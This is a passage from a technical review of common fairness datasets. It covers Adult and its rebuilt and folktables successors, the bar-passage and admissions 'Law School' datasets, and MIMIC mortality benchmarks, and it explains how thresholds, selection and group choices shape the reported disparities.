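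Row counts for Adult differ across the literature partly because papers handle missing values differently. *FairlyUncertain* uses the 45,222 complete rows. *Bias Begins with Data* presents the FairGround software, which fills in missing values by default but can also drop the incomplete rows or the affected columns, so two people using it can end up with different tables.

The dollar amounts also contain errors because the Census Bureau capped capital gains at $99,999 to prevent anyone from identifying rich respondents, and because people tend to under-report their income in household surveys.

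### How Ding and colleagues rebuilt the data

Adult records only whether an income is above $50,000, so nobody could test another threshold without going back to the original survey. The documentation did not name the survey, and the Census Bureau runs several. Ding and colleagues used a clue from a closely related dataset that Kohavi had also helped create. They traced Adult to the 1994 annual supplement on social and economic conditions from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households.

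The supplement has more than 400 variables, and Adult's documentation does not give any column's original name. For each column, the researchers searched for candidate variables and translated the survey's codes into Adult's. They then looked for each Adult row's nearest match in the table they had rebuilt so far, and accepted a candidate only if every Adult row had an exact match on that variable and all those already accepted.

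This worked for 13 of the 15 columns (the 14 features and the label). Native country matched for every row only after the researchers recoded Russia and Guyana as "unknown", and they could not explain why. None of the survey's weights matched fnlwgt exactly. Becker had used that weight as a filter, which is probably why the rebuilt table has 49,531 people, 689 more than the original. The researchers named the rebuilt table IPUMS Adult, after the service that supplied the survey data. Its main advantage over the original is that it gives each person's income in dollars.

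### Why poorer groups look better served

The median income in 1994 was $26,000. An income of $50,000 was at the 76th percentile overall, but the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. Ding and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the original Adult data and found it more accurate for these two groups than for people in general. They call this atypical, since models often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups.

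The threshold can produce this pattern without any difference in how the model treats the groups. If p is a group's base rate, then

accuracy = p × (true positive rate) + (1 − p) × (1 − false positive rate).

Suppose that in every group, a model identifies 60% of high earners and wrongly flags 7% of low earners. It classifies 93% of low earners correctly but only 60% of high earners, so its accuracy is higher in groups with fewer high earners. The last row of the table gives each group's accuracy under these invented rates.

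| | Everyone | Black people | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile of a $50,000 income | 76th | 88th | 89th |
| Share above $50,000 | 24% | 12% | 11% |
| Accuracy of the logistic regression | 85% | 91.4% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy if error rates were the same in every group | 85% | 89% | 89% |

Identical error rates would put both groups about four points ahead. A model that predicted an income of $50,000 or less for every woman would be right for 89% of them, so high accuracy for women is little evidence that the model correctly identifies those who earn more.

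The true positive rate, by contrast, is lower for Black people. On the rebuilt data, Ding and colleagues also trained a gradient boosted model, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. It identified 58.0% of white high earners but 46.5% of Black high earners, an equal opportunity gap of 11.5 points. A researcher can therefore conclude that Black people are better or worse served than white people, depending on whether the comparison uses accuracy on Adult or true positive rates on nearly the same records.

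### What happens when the threshold moves

Because their data recorded income in dollars, Ding and colleagues could vary the income threshold from $6,000 to about $70,000. At each threshold they trained a new gradient boosted model and measured its accuracy and the gaps between men and women. They then applied three mitigation methods. Learning fair representations (LFR) re-encodes the data before training to satisfy a fairness criterion while keeping as much information as possible. ExpGrad imposes the fairness constraint during training. Post-processing adjusts the score threshold for each group without changing the trained model.

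Accuracy, the demographic parity gap and the equal opportunity gap all varied substantially with the income threshold. Closing either gap reduced accuracy significantly more at thresholds near $25,000 than at thresholds near $50,000. A likely reason is that a perfect model would predict positive for half of all people with the threshold at the median, but for only 24% at $50,000. The gap between men and women can therefore be larger at the median, and closing it means changing more predictions. A mitigation method that reduces accuracy only slightly on the standard Adult label could reduce it much more on the same people with the threshold at the median.

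When ExpGrad enforced demographic parity, the remaining equal opportunity gap rose steadily with the threshold. At high thresholds, there were so few positive labels that its confidence intervals became wide, and it was hard to tell which method did better.

Part of LFR's result may come from tuning, since the researchers chose its settings at the $50,000 threshold and kept them for all the others. Tuning does not explain the whole pattern, because ExpGrad ran with its default settings, and a second experiment that left out LFR and enforced equal opportunity gave very similar results.

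Some later papers use the adjustable threshold. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025), which studies how anonymising data affects fairness, sets the threshold in the rebuilt Adult at the median by default and then varies it. Others still use the original file with its single threshold. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) combines income and education to make a three-class label.

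### Folktables, the proposed replacement

Ding and colleagues also built new datasets to replace Adult and released them through the Python package folktables. The data come from the American Community Survey (ACS), which the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. Federal law requires people to answer it, so response rates are high. The package defines five prediction tasks. The table describes them for 2018 and compares the accuracy of always predicting the more common label with that of a gradient boosted model.

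| Task | Positive label | People included | Rows | More common label | Boosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | Over 16, working, income of at least $100 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Has public health insurance | Under 65, income below $30,000 | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | Same address as a year ago | Aged 18 to 35 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
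| ACSEmployment | Employed | Aged 16 to 90 | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| ACSTravelTime | Commute longer than 20 minutes | Over 16, employed | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

The tasks differ a good deal in how much the model improves on a constant prediction. On ACSMobility it improves by only 2.1 points, so a small demographic parity gap there may just mean that the model predicts the same outcome for nearly everyone.

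The row counts come from a revised version of the paper. The conference version by Ding and colleagues lists 1,599,229 people for ACSIncome and 2,320,013 for ACSEmployment, with the same description of who is included and the same accuracies. Both sets of numbers appear in later work. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), a comparison of mitigation methods across 11,000 trained models, reports 2.3 million rows for ACSEmployment, while the largest dataset in FairGround has more than 3.2 million. The replacement for Adult therefore has the same ambiguity about its rows that makes results on Adult and COMPAS hard to compare.

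ACSIncome uses Adult's $50,000 threshold by default so that it can replace Adult, but users can change the threshold. After 24 years of rising wages, the same threshold creates a different prediction task, because about 37% of the people in ACSIncome are above it, compared with 24% in Adult. *Where to Intervene?* uses both datasets but moves the ACSIncome threshold to the median, about $38,000. If a method behaves differently on the two datasets in that paper, the cause could be the survey, the year or the position of the threshold.

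### Results by state and year

Each folktables task is available for all 50 states and Puerto Rico for every year from 2014 to 2018, which makes 255 datasets per task. Ding and colleagues used these datasets to test how far a fairness result holds outside the data that produced it. Their main experiments use ACSIncome and measure the demographic parity gap between white and Black people.

The first experiments trained and tested models within single states. Post-processing reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others. LFR reduced the gap by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others. With the same code and survey, a paper that tested LFR on only one state could have reported that it works or that it doesn't, depending on the state.

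Accuracy and the gap both changed unpredictably when models were moved between states. The researchers trained models on California, Texas, Indiana and New York and tested each on the other 49 states. A model that post-processing had brought to parity in its home state could lose parity elsewhere. Some of this variation is probably chance, because a few states have small Black populations, but results from one state are still weak evidence of how a model will perform in another.

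The demographic parity gap varied less across years than across states. Models trained on national data from 2014 became slightly less accurate on each later year up to 2018, but their parity gap stayed nearly constant. Models with mitigation followed the same pattern, so one that satisfied parity in 2014 still did in 2018. Four years is a short period, and the researchers do not explain why the gap varied more across states.

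Another experiment compared one national model with separate models for each state. The gap is the share of white people predicted positive minus the share of Black people predicted positive.

| | National: accuracy | National: gap (points) | By state: accuracy | By state: gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 81.7% | 17.7 | 82.8% | 16.9 |
| LFR | 78.7% | 16.6 | 79.4% | 14.0 |
| Post-processing | 79.2% | 0.3 | 80.2% | −0.6 |

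Ding and colleagues conclude that applying mitigation state by state gives better accuracy for the country as a whole. For post-processing, the improvement comes from the models, not the mitigation. State models are 1.1 points more accurate before any mitigation, and post-processing then lowers accuracy by about the same amount, 2.5 points nationally and 2.6 by state. With LFR, the choice matters more for fairness, as LFR lowers the gap by 1.1 points when applied nationally and by 2.9 when applied by state.

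### Why more data did not close the gap

Researchers often propose reducing disparities by collecting more, and more representative, data. This has worked for images. After researchers showed that commercial face analysis made far more errors on darker-skinned women, IBM retrained its model on a more diverse set of photographs and reported a tenfold drop in error for that group. Ding and colleagues looked for a similar effect in census data by comparing the rebuilt Adult with ACSIncome, which has more than 30 times as many people.

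| | Rebuilt Adult, 1994 | ACSIncome, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 49,531 | 1,599,229 |
| Accuracy | 86.4% | 80.8% |
| True positive rate, white people | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| True positive rate, Black people | 46.5% | 51.7% |
| Equal opportunity gap (points) | 11.5 | 14.8 |

The gap grew by 3.3 points. The researchers' explanation is that a photograph contains the information a model needs to classify it correctly, so more examples can push the error towards zero for every group, while a census record doesn't contain enough information to determine income. Two people with the same age, education, occupation and hours can earn very different amounts, and a model can't learn which of them earns more from any number of similar records. Some errors are therefore unavoidable, and if base rates differ between groups, calibration still conflicts with equal error rates.

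The best of the 16 algorithms that Kohavi and Becker list had an error rate of 14.05% on Adult in the 1990s. The gradient boosted model of 2021 still had an error rate of 13.6% on the rebuilt data, which suggests that the features limit accuracy more than the algorithms do.

Ding and colleagues also take the comparison as evidence that the passage of time, and the social progress that came with it, does not necessarily reduce disparities. The evidence for this is weaker because the survey changed between the two columns of the table, and the threshold fell from the 76th percentile to about the 63rd. Their own experiment showed that moving the threshold changes the equal opportunity gap, so the gaps of 11.5 points in 1994 and 14.8 points in 2018 cannot show whether the disparity in the same task widened or narrowed.

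### What the replacement leaves unsolved

Folktables is much larger, more recent and better documented than Adult, but it still covers only the United States, which Ding and colleagues call an obvious limitation. The field shares this limitation, since nearly 60% of the datasets in FairGround are American.

The prediction tasks are also still artificial. Fabris and colleagues describe Adult's task as contrived and see little social use in predicting income from such characteristics. The same objection applies to ACSIncome, and perhaps more strongly to predicting whether a young adult has moved house. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* gives the example of a bank that predicts whether a client's income exceeds $50,000. But the harm would come from what the bank does with the prediction, which census data do not record. Without a specific decision to consider, researchers cannot say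 whether a false positive is worse than a false negative, so they have no good reason to prefer one fairness measure to another. Ding and colleagues offer the data for comparing methods and do not present their results as findings about inequality in income or employment.

Five years after its release, folktables is regularly used alongside Adult. The Fairlearn user guide's page *Adult Census Dataset* introduces folktables as the intended replacement. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* builds its census tasks by combining the five folktables prediction problems with three sensitive attributes and eight states. Other fields have been slower to adopt folktables. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* found Adult in 33 of 48 works, compared with 4 for ACSEmployment, 3 for ACSIncome and 1 for ACSPublicCoverage, all of which are folktables tasks. *A Systematic Mapping on Software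 Fairness*, which covers 95 studies, does not include folktables among the nine datasets it lists.

Size is one of the main advantages of folktables, but it can also deter researchers. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* used small versions of all five tasks because the full versions were too large. The ACS table in *FairlyUncertain* has only 16,249 people, about a third as many as Adult.

The rebuilt version of Adult is a reasonable compromise for researchers who need to compare their results with earlier work. It covers nearly the same people and lets researchers report results at both the $50,000 threshold and the median.

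## Law school records: bar passage and admissions

Fairness papers use the name "Law School" for two unrelated datasets. One follows students who entered American law schools in 1991 and records whether they passed the bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers. The other contains applications to law schools from 2005 to 2007 and records whether the school admitted the applicant. About 95% of the students in the first dataset passed the bar, and about 26% of the applications in the second led to admission. Many papers that use the first dataset describe their task as predicting admission, although everyone in it had already been admitted.

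### The bar passage study

The bar passage data come from the Law School Admission Council (LSAC), the nonprofit that runs the LSAT admission test. In the late 1980s, rumours circulated that very few graduates of colour passed the bar, and nobody had national figures to check them. LSAC agreed in 1989 to fund a study. *LSAC National Longitudinal Bar Passage Study* (Wightman, 1998) reports the results.

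About 40,000 students entered law school in autumn 1991, and 27,478 of them, at 163 schools, agreed to release their records. By the end of the study 24,814 had graduated, and Wightman obtained bar results for 23,103. Fourteen states refused to supply results, so she relied on law schools and on published lists of people who had passed. These lists, which leave out failures, were the only source for just 967 students. A pass in any state counted as a pass.

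The study gives two pass rates, one for the first attempt and one for all attempts over roughly two years after graduation.

| Group | Students | Passed first time | Passed eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19,285 | 91.9% | 96.7% |
| Black | 1,368 | 61.4% | 77.6% |
| Asian American | 961 | 80.7% | 91.9% |
| Hispanic (other) | 520 | 74.8% | 89.0% |
| Mexican American | 398 | 75.9% | 88.4% |
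| Puerto Rican | 128 | 69.5% | 79.7% |
| American Indian | 107 | 66.4% | 82.2% |
| Other | 319 | 83.1% | 91.5% |
| All | 23,086 | 88.6% | 94.8% |

Contrary to the rumours, most students in every group became eligible to practise. The gap in base rates between white and Black students is still large, at 30.5 points for passing on the first attempt and 19.0 points for eventually passing. Although the gap is smaller for eventual passing, the ratio of failure rates is higher. Black students were 4.8 times as likely as white students to fail the first time and 6.7 times as likely never to pass. The gap between men and women is under two points on either label, so a paper that uses sex as its sensitive attribute starts with almost no disparity in the label.

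Later papers define the bar passage label differently. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* defines it as passing on the first try. *Privilege Scores* (2025), which proposes a measure of how much a person gains or loses from a sensitive attribute, defines it as ultimately passing. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) says that the data record a pass on the first or second attempt, but then treats the label as eventual passing. By Wightman's counts, 93.2% of students passed within two attempts. In the version of the data that Balagopalan and colleagues used, 95% of the labels are positive, which matches eventual passing.

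Other papers use the same students to predict grades. *Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty* (2022) predicts law school grades for 22,368 students and reports that 88.2% of them are white, compared with 83.5% in Wightman's table. White students and the three Hispanic groups in her table together make up 88.1%, so the file probably counts Hispanic students as white.

### The admissions data

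The second dataset comes from Project SEAPHE, a research project on admissions preferences. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) describes it as covering 124,557 individuals and all public law schools in the United States, though the paper's statistical tests include only 96,584 individuals. The label is whether the school admitted the applicant, and a model that rejected every applicant would be right 74% of the time.

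According to *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues, 2025), what is apparently the same dataset contains over 100,000 applications from 2005 to 2007, with LSAT scores, college grades, race, gender and residency. If each row is an application, a person who applied to several schools appears several times, and a random split can put that person in both the training and test sets.

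Some papers use a third source under the same name. *Few-Shot Fairness* (2024), a study of language models as classifiers, uses "Law School" data consisting of 19,789 applications from 2013 to 2019, self-reported by applicants on a public website. The label is again admission, but the dataset has about as many rows as several bar passage versions, so readers can't tell them apart by size.

### How papers confuse them

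LSAC's name probably causes some of the confusion, because "Law School Admission Council data" sounds like data about admissions. Balagopalan and colleagues list "college admissions" among their four settings and simulate an admissions officer who relies on the predictions, although their label is bar passage. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* says that the 1991 data contain "law school admission records". *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* analyses them under the heading "Admissions" and calls the students applicants. *Privilege Scores* presents them as data on acceptance rates and uses the example of a woman rejected by a law school because a model gives her a low chance of completing the degree.

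Sinigaglia and colleagues describe the admissions data, but their link appears to lead to the library record for Wightman's report. They write that they found no public copy of the dataset and therefore did not test their method on it.

One reasonable argument for using bar passage to study admissions is that schools might want to predict it, whereas a model trained on admission decisions learns to imitate past committees, including any bias they had. But bar passage outcomes exist only for people whom a school admitted.

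### What selection does to the data

Admission can change how strongly a test score appears to predict bar passage. Suppose 400 people from each of two groups apply to a law school. In both groups, half have a high test score. Half of group A and a quarter of group B have high college grades, and within each group grades are unrelated to scores. An applicant with neither a high score nor high grades would have a 50% chance of passing the bar, an applicant with only one of these would have a 70% chance, and an applicant with both would have a 90% chance. The school admits everyone who has at least one of the two.

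| | A: all applicants | A: admitted | B: all applicants | B: admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 400 | 300 | 400 | 250 |
| Pass rate, high score | 80% | 80% | 75% | 75% |
| Pass rate, low score | 60% | 70% | 55% | 70% |
| Difference (points) | 20 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Pass rate, whole group | 70% | 76.7% | 65% | 74% |

Among applicants in both groups, a high score adds 20 percentage points to the bar passage rate. The school then rejects everyone with both a low score and low grades, so the only low scorers left have high grades and pass more often. Among admitted students, a high score seems to add only 10 points in group A and 5 in group B. An analyst who had only these students' records might conclude that the test predicts bar passage poorly, and worse for group B. The gap in pass rates between the groups also shrinks, from 5 points to 2.7.

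A model that uses both scores and grades avoids this mistake, because among students with high grades a high score still adds 20 points. But committees also read essays and references, which the bar passage data do not include. If the example used strong references instead of grades, no model fitted to the students' records could recover the true effect of the score. The records also include nobody with both a low score and low grades, so any prediction for such an applicant is a guess based on students with higher scores or grades.

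Wightman suspected a similar effect in her own results, where socioeconomic status had a correlation of only 0.06 with passing the bar. She suggests that earlier stages of education may already have filtered out the people whose socioeconomic status held them back.

Black students made up 6.8% of the study's participants but 5.9% of those with bar results, mainly because they withdrew from law school at a higher rate. If the 6.8% figure applies to the 27,478 students who consented, about 27% of Black participants have no bar result, compared with 16% of all participants. The racial gap in becoming a lawyer is therefore probably wider than the gap in bar passage.

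These limits also apply to good results. The model in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* predicts whether students eventually pass the bar with an AUROC of 0.79. It is well calibrated for Black and Hispanic students over a range of predictions, and for white students when the predicted chance of passing is above about 90%, as it is for nearly all of them. But these results cover only students who enrolled and took the bar, so the model could be badly calibrated for applicants whom law schools rejected.

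### The counterfactual fairness example

In the best-known use of the bar passage study in fairness research, *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), Kusner, Loftus and colleagues predicted students' first-year law school grades rather than bar passage. They call a prediction counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group, with everything that group membership does not affect held fixed. Checking this requires a causal model to specify which of the person's characteristics would have been different.

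Their model assumes that each student has an unobserved level of knowledge, K, and that K, race (R) and sex (S) together determine college grades (GPA), the LSAT score and first-year grades (FYA):

- K ~ Normal(0, 1)
- GPA ~ Normal(a₁ + b₁K + c₁R + d₁S, σ)
- LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(a₂ + b₂K + c₂R + d₂S))
- FYA ~ Normal(b₃K + c₃R + d₃S, 1)

The first fair predictor estimates K for each student and uses only that estimate. The second doesn't use K. It predicts from how far each student's GPA and LSAT score are above or below the values expected for their race and sex. If the average LSAT score were 38 for white students and 30 for Black students, this predictor would treat a white student with 38 and a Black student with 30 as equal on the test.

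The researchers compared these predictors with two ordinary models by changing each student's race in the causal model and predicting again. The ordinary models' predictions shifted, even when race was not an input, because the simulated change also altered the student's GPA and LSAT score. Changing sex had little effect because sex was only weakly linked to GPA and LSAT score in the fitted causal model. The fair predictors were somewhat less accurate, with a root mean squared error of 0.929 for the one based on K and 0.918 for the one based on the remainders, compared with 0.873 for the ordinary model with all inputs and 0.894 for the one without race and sex.

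These results depend heavily on the assumption that K has the same distribution in every racial group. Under this assumption, any average difference in scores between races must come from an effect of race on the scores, not from differences in knowledge. Nobody observed K, so the data can't be used to test this assumption. If unequal schooling gives some groups less preparation, then race affects K itself, and a predictor based on K is no longer counterfactually fair. In the second predictor, the remainders average zero in every group, so a linear model gives every group the same average prediction, which brings counterfactual fairness close to demographic parity in this example.

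Selection further undermines the assumption. Even if K is unrelated to race among applicants, the two can be related among students who enrol, because schools admit people partly on their scores and many also considered race. Selection makes scores and grades related in the same way in the example above. The causal model has no admission step, so it can't account for this.

### Whether test scores and grades are fair predictors

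Kusner and colleagues treat test scores and grades as partly a product of race. Others treat them as legitimate predictors, and Wightman's results give that view some support. LSAT scores and law school grades were the strongest predictors of passing the bar in every group she studied. A model with only these two predictors had an AUROC of about 0.87, and adding college grades or socioeconomic status made no practical difference.

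Among students with below-average LSAT scores, 94.4% of white students and 75.1% of Black students eventually passed the bar. The white students in that range had higher scores, but Wightman found that this explained only part of the gap. A model that ignores race may therefore overestimate Black students' chances of passing. Wightman also concluded that schools were right to consider more than scores and grades when admitting students, since 84.7% of students of colour eventually passed despite entering with lower averages on both.

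Law school grades are a more doubtful input. The version of the data in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* includes first-year and final law school grades, which admissions officers could not have. The grades also reflect what happens to students at law school. *A Forked River Runs Through Law School* (2018) analysed the same study and found that law schools widen the academic differences between racial groups that exist at entry, and that neither preparation, effort nor social class fully explains this. The law professor Richard Sander instead argued in 2004 that admissions preferences placed Black students at schools where they were likely to get low grades, which then hurt their chances on the bar. Critics dispute this, but if either account is right, a model that uses law school grades wrongly attributes the school's effect to the student.

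Scott, Pals and Wilson (2024), in *Predicting Bar Success*, studied 15,068 students who graduated from 39 law schools between 2014 and 2023. First-year law school grades accounted for 73% of the LSAT's effect on passing the bar the first time, and for 81% of the effect of college grades. The LSAT predicts bar passage mostly because it predicts how students do in their first year. First-year grades are therefore a more natural label than bar passage for studying the test, especially since LSAC itself recommends using the LSAT only to predict early performance in law school.

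Whether the inputs are fair also depends on how a school uses the prediction. A school that wants to find students who need help preparing for the bar can use any accurate predictor, whatever caused a student's low score, because no one loses a place as a result. If the school uses the same score to decide admissions, earlier disadvantage becomes a reason to reject an applicant.

Bar passage may be a flawed label. *Examining the Bar Exam* found that law schools with more Black and Hispanic students have lower first-time pass rates after accounting for LSAT scores and grades, and calls for a close review of the exam's questions and grading. These are school averages, so they can't show whether the exam treats equally able people differently. Wightman's study can't show this either, because it has no information on the exams' content.

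## MIMIC: hospital records used to predict death in intensive care

MIMIC, short for Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, is a database of timed measurements, treatments and notes. To build a table from it, researchers decide what counts as a row, which hours of a stay to give the model and which patients to leave out. The usual label is death in hospital, which is harder to misrecord than an offence or an income. But clinicians influence both the features and the label, because they choose which tests to order and, with patients and families, when to stop treatment.

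### Two databases from one hospital

MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, the two versions in current use, both come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital of Harvard Medical School in Boston. MIMIC-III covers intensive care stays from 2001 to 2012. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes its successor, which contains measurements, orders, diagnoses, procedures, treatments and free-text notes with identifying details removed. Version 3.0 of MIMIC-IV covers 2008 to 2022 and includes 94,458 intensive care stays, according to a study of heart surgery patients, *Association of preoperative albumin-corrected anion gap with 28-day mortality*. The two databases overlap by several years, so the same result in both is not independent confirmation.

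Anyone can download COMPAS or Adult, but access to MIMIC is restricted. MIT, which produces the database with the hospital, requires researchers to take a course in human subjects research, register with the medical data repository PhysioNet and sign a data use agreement. The licence from PhysioNet (2026) forbids any attempt to identify a patient. PhysioNet also prohibits sharing the data with third parties, including online language models that retain what users send them. Researchers therefore can't simply post their processed data with a paper, and others have to rebuild it from the code.

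### How a stay becomes a row

The most widely used method of preparing the MIMIC data comes from Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2019), in *Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data*. They started with more than 60,000 intensive care stays in MIMIC-III and dropped patients under 18. They also dropped every hospital admission with several intensive care stays or a transfer between units, because it is hard to tell which stay the outcome belongs to. This left 42,276 stays.

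They then kept 17 variables, including heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, blood glucose and the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how conscious a patient is. Even a simple variable such as weight takes some work, because the database stores it under eight different codes, in a mixture of kilograms, pounds and ounces.

For the mortality task, the model uses data from the first 48 hours of a stay. The researchers excluded stays that were shorter than this, had an unknown length or had no measurements in that time, which removed half of the remaining stays and left 21,139. The label is positive if the patient died before leaving the hospital, which happened in 2,797 stays (13.2%). Balagopalan and colleagues, whose MIMIC table has the same number of rows, describe their label as death in intensive care. If they used the benchmark's label, their label also includes patients who died later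 on an ordinary ward.

The 48-hour rule removes everyone who died or recovered quickly. If people in one group tend to arrive in worse condition and die on the first day, the benchmark will understate that group's death rate, and an audit on this data can't detect this.

Logistic regression needs one row per stay, so Harutyunyan and colleagues summarized each variable over seven overlapping periods: the whole 48 hours, and the first and last 10%, 25% and 50%. They calculated six statistics for each period: the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, skew (how lopsided the values are) and number of measurements. With 17 variables, this gives 17 × 7 × 6 = 714 features. They replaced missing features with the average from the training set.

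Their neural networks receive one value per variable for each hour instead. If an hour has no measurement, the program carries the last one forward, or uses a preset "normal" value if there is no earlier measurement. The networks also receive a yes-or-no column, called a mask, that marks which values are real measurements.

### What one row leaves out

Summary statistics can hide the order of events. If one patient's blood pressure falls steadily from 90 to 60 over two days and another's rises steadily from 60 to 90, both have the same minimum, maximum and mean, although the first patient may be deteriorating and the second recovering. The benchmark's 714 features distinguish the two patients because they include separate averages for the start and end of the stay, but smaller tables may not.

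*Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset* (Meng, Trinh and colleagues, 2022) tested five neural networks. One used a table that reduced most hourly measurements to a minimum, maximum and mean, and had an AUROC of 0.900. The other four used the hourly values and had AUROCs between 0.937 and 0.955. The difference was larger for the group on which each model performed worst, with an AUROC of 0.832 for the summary table and between 0.883 and 0.918 for the hourly values. The networks also differed in design, so the data format may explain only part of the difference.

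### How the choice of groups changes the gap

Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022), in *Peeking into a black box*, rebuilt the benchmark's 21,139 stays and calculated death rates by sex, insurance, race and age. The table shows the groups with the lowest and highest rates for each. Medicare is the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, and Medicaid is the programme for people with very low incomes.

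| Attribute | Lowest death rate | Highest death rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Men, 13.0% | Women, 13.5% | 0.5 |
| Insurance | Private, 10.2% | Medicare, 15.3% | 5.1 |
| Race or ethnicity | Hispanic, 8.1% | Other, 18.7% | 10.6 |
| Age | 18 to 29, 5.6% | 90 and over, 21.8% | 16.2 |

Even a perfect model would have these demographic parity gaps. Balagopalan and colleagues compared patients by sex, the attribute with by far the smallest difference, which helps explain why the gap they found on MIMIC was only 1.4 points. Comparing the same patients by age, with the same label, would probably have produced a much larger gap.

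Demographic parity across age groups would make little sense for mortality prediction, because it would require a model to predict death equally often for the young and the old. Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about predicting which emergency patients a hospital will admit, in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*. Admission rates differ markedly between groups, so demographic parity would push the predicted rates away from the real ones. They prefer to compare calibration or error rates, and most audits of mortality models also compare performance.

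### The benchmark model at two hospitals

Röösli and colleagues audited the benchmark's best neural network for a single task. They tested it on MIMIC, then on 6,407 stays at Stanford from 2014 to 2019, and then retrained it on the Stanford data. The group comparisons in the last two rows use AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve, which focuses on the rarer positive cases. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

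| | Trained and tested on MIMIC | Trained on MIMIC, tested at Stanford | Trained and tested at Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate in test data | 11.6% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| AUROC | 0.86 (0.84–0.88) | 0.83 (0.81–0.84) | 0.87 (0.84–0.90) |
| Accuracy | 89.6% | 90.7% | 91.2% |
| True positive rate | 25.5% (21.1–29.9) | 18.6% (15.6–21.6) | 18.4% (11.2–26.5) |
| Black patients compared with white | Worse | Worse | Much worse |
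| Medicaid patients compared with privately insured | Worse | No clear difference | Worse |

The high accuracy figures are misleading because predicting survival for everyone would be right 88.4% of the time on MIMIC and 89.8% at Stanford. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the model misses about three-quarters of the deaths in MIMIC and four-fifths of those at Stanford.

The insurance gap on MIMIC is hard to explain by differences in death rates, because 8.5% of Medicaid patients and 8.3% of privately insured patients in the test data died. The gap disappeared when the same model was used on Stanford patients. Worse performance for Black patients was more consistent, appearing in all three tests.

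The size of these gaps is uncertain because the paper shows group results only as charts and few patients died. If the MIMIC test set has the same mix of patients as the whole cohort, it includes about 30 deaths among Black patients and 24 among Medicaid patients. If the researchers set aside 15% of Stanford patients for testing, as the benchmark does, the retrained model's especially poor result for Black patients may depend on about four deaths.

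The MIMIC model underestimated the risk of death overall. On average, it predicted a risk of 10.4% on MIMIC, where the actual rate was 11.6%, and 7.0% at Stanford, where the rate was 10.2%. It underestimated risk most for Medicare patients, who also had more chronic illness than other patients with the same risk score. On MIMIC, it slightly overestimated risk for Medicaid patients. An auditor who compared predicted with actual risk would therefore be more concerned about older people than about the people on low incomes identified by comparing AUROC.

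### Audits on MIMIC-IV

Meng and colleagues used 43,005 stays in MIMIC-IV to compare their models' AUROC by ethnicity, sex, marital status, age and insurance. They called the models fair in general, especially across ethnic groups. The largest AUROC gap between groups within any attribute was 0.08. They did not report confidence intervals for the gaps or test the models at another hospital.

Meng and colleagues' audit differs from that of Röösli and colleagues in several ways that could explain the disagreement. They use the first 24 hours of data instead of 48, include only each patient's first stay, and drop people with unclear demographic records. Their models have 164 inputs instead of 17, including race and a list of diagnoses. Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that diagnosis codes in MIMIC-III have no timestamps. If this is also true of MIMIC-IV, some of the diagnoses may date from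 after the first day. Meng and colleagues also combine Medicaid and Medicare into one group, so they could not have found a problem specific to Medicaid.

Averaging over models also hides some of the variation. Among patients with blood cancers or cancers that had spread, Meng and colleagues report a largest gap of 0.11 across their five models. But for the model that used the summary table, the AUROC was 0.795 for all patients with these cancers and 0.546, barely better than guessing, for the smallest group of them. The best model's lowest AUROC for any group was 0.845, compared with 0.884 overall.

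Later audits that report confidence intervals find their clearest gaps by age. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (October 2026) uses data from the first six hours of a stay to predict death within 30 days. In a MIMIC-IV test set of 9,806, the AUROC was 0.955 for patients aged 18 to 49 (95% interval 0.942 to 0.968) and 0.853 for those aged 80 or over (0.829 to 0.875). AUROC varied much less across racial groups, from 0.878 to 0.914, and differences by sex were modest. *Responsible AI for Sepsis Prediction* (2026) found a similar decline with age among sepsis patients, from 0.935 in the youngest group to 0.826 in the oldest, with intervals that do not overlap.

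The age pattern extends beyond models trained on MIMIC. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* (2026) tested a standard clinical measure of how badly a patient's organs are failing on 64,015 MIMIC-IV patients. The score was worse at distinguishing patients who died from those who survived when the patients were older, and it also did worse for people whose main language was not English. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025) trained a mortality model on 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and found that its performance varied by age but not by sex.

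Meng and colleagues found that groups with higher death rates tended to have lower AUROCs, with a correlation of −0.92. One likely reason is that the few young patients who die are usually much sicker than other young patients, whereas many old patients have a substantial risk and those who die look more like those who survive. If so, better training might not remove much of the gap in AUROC between groups.

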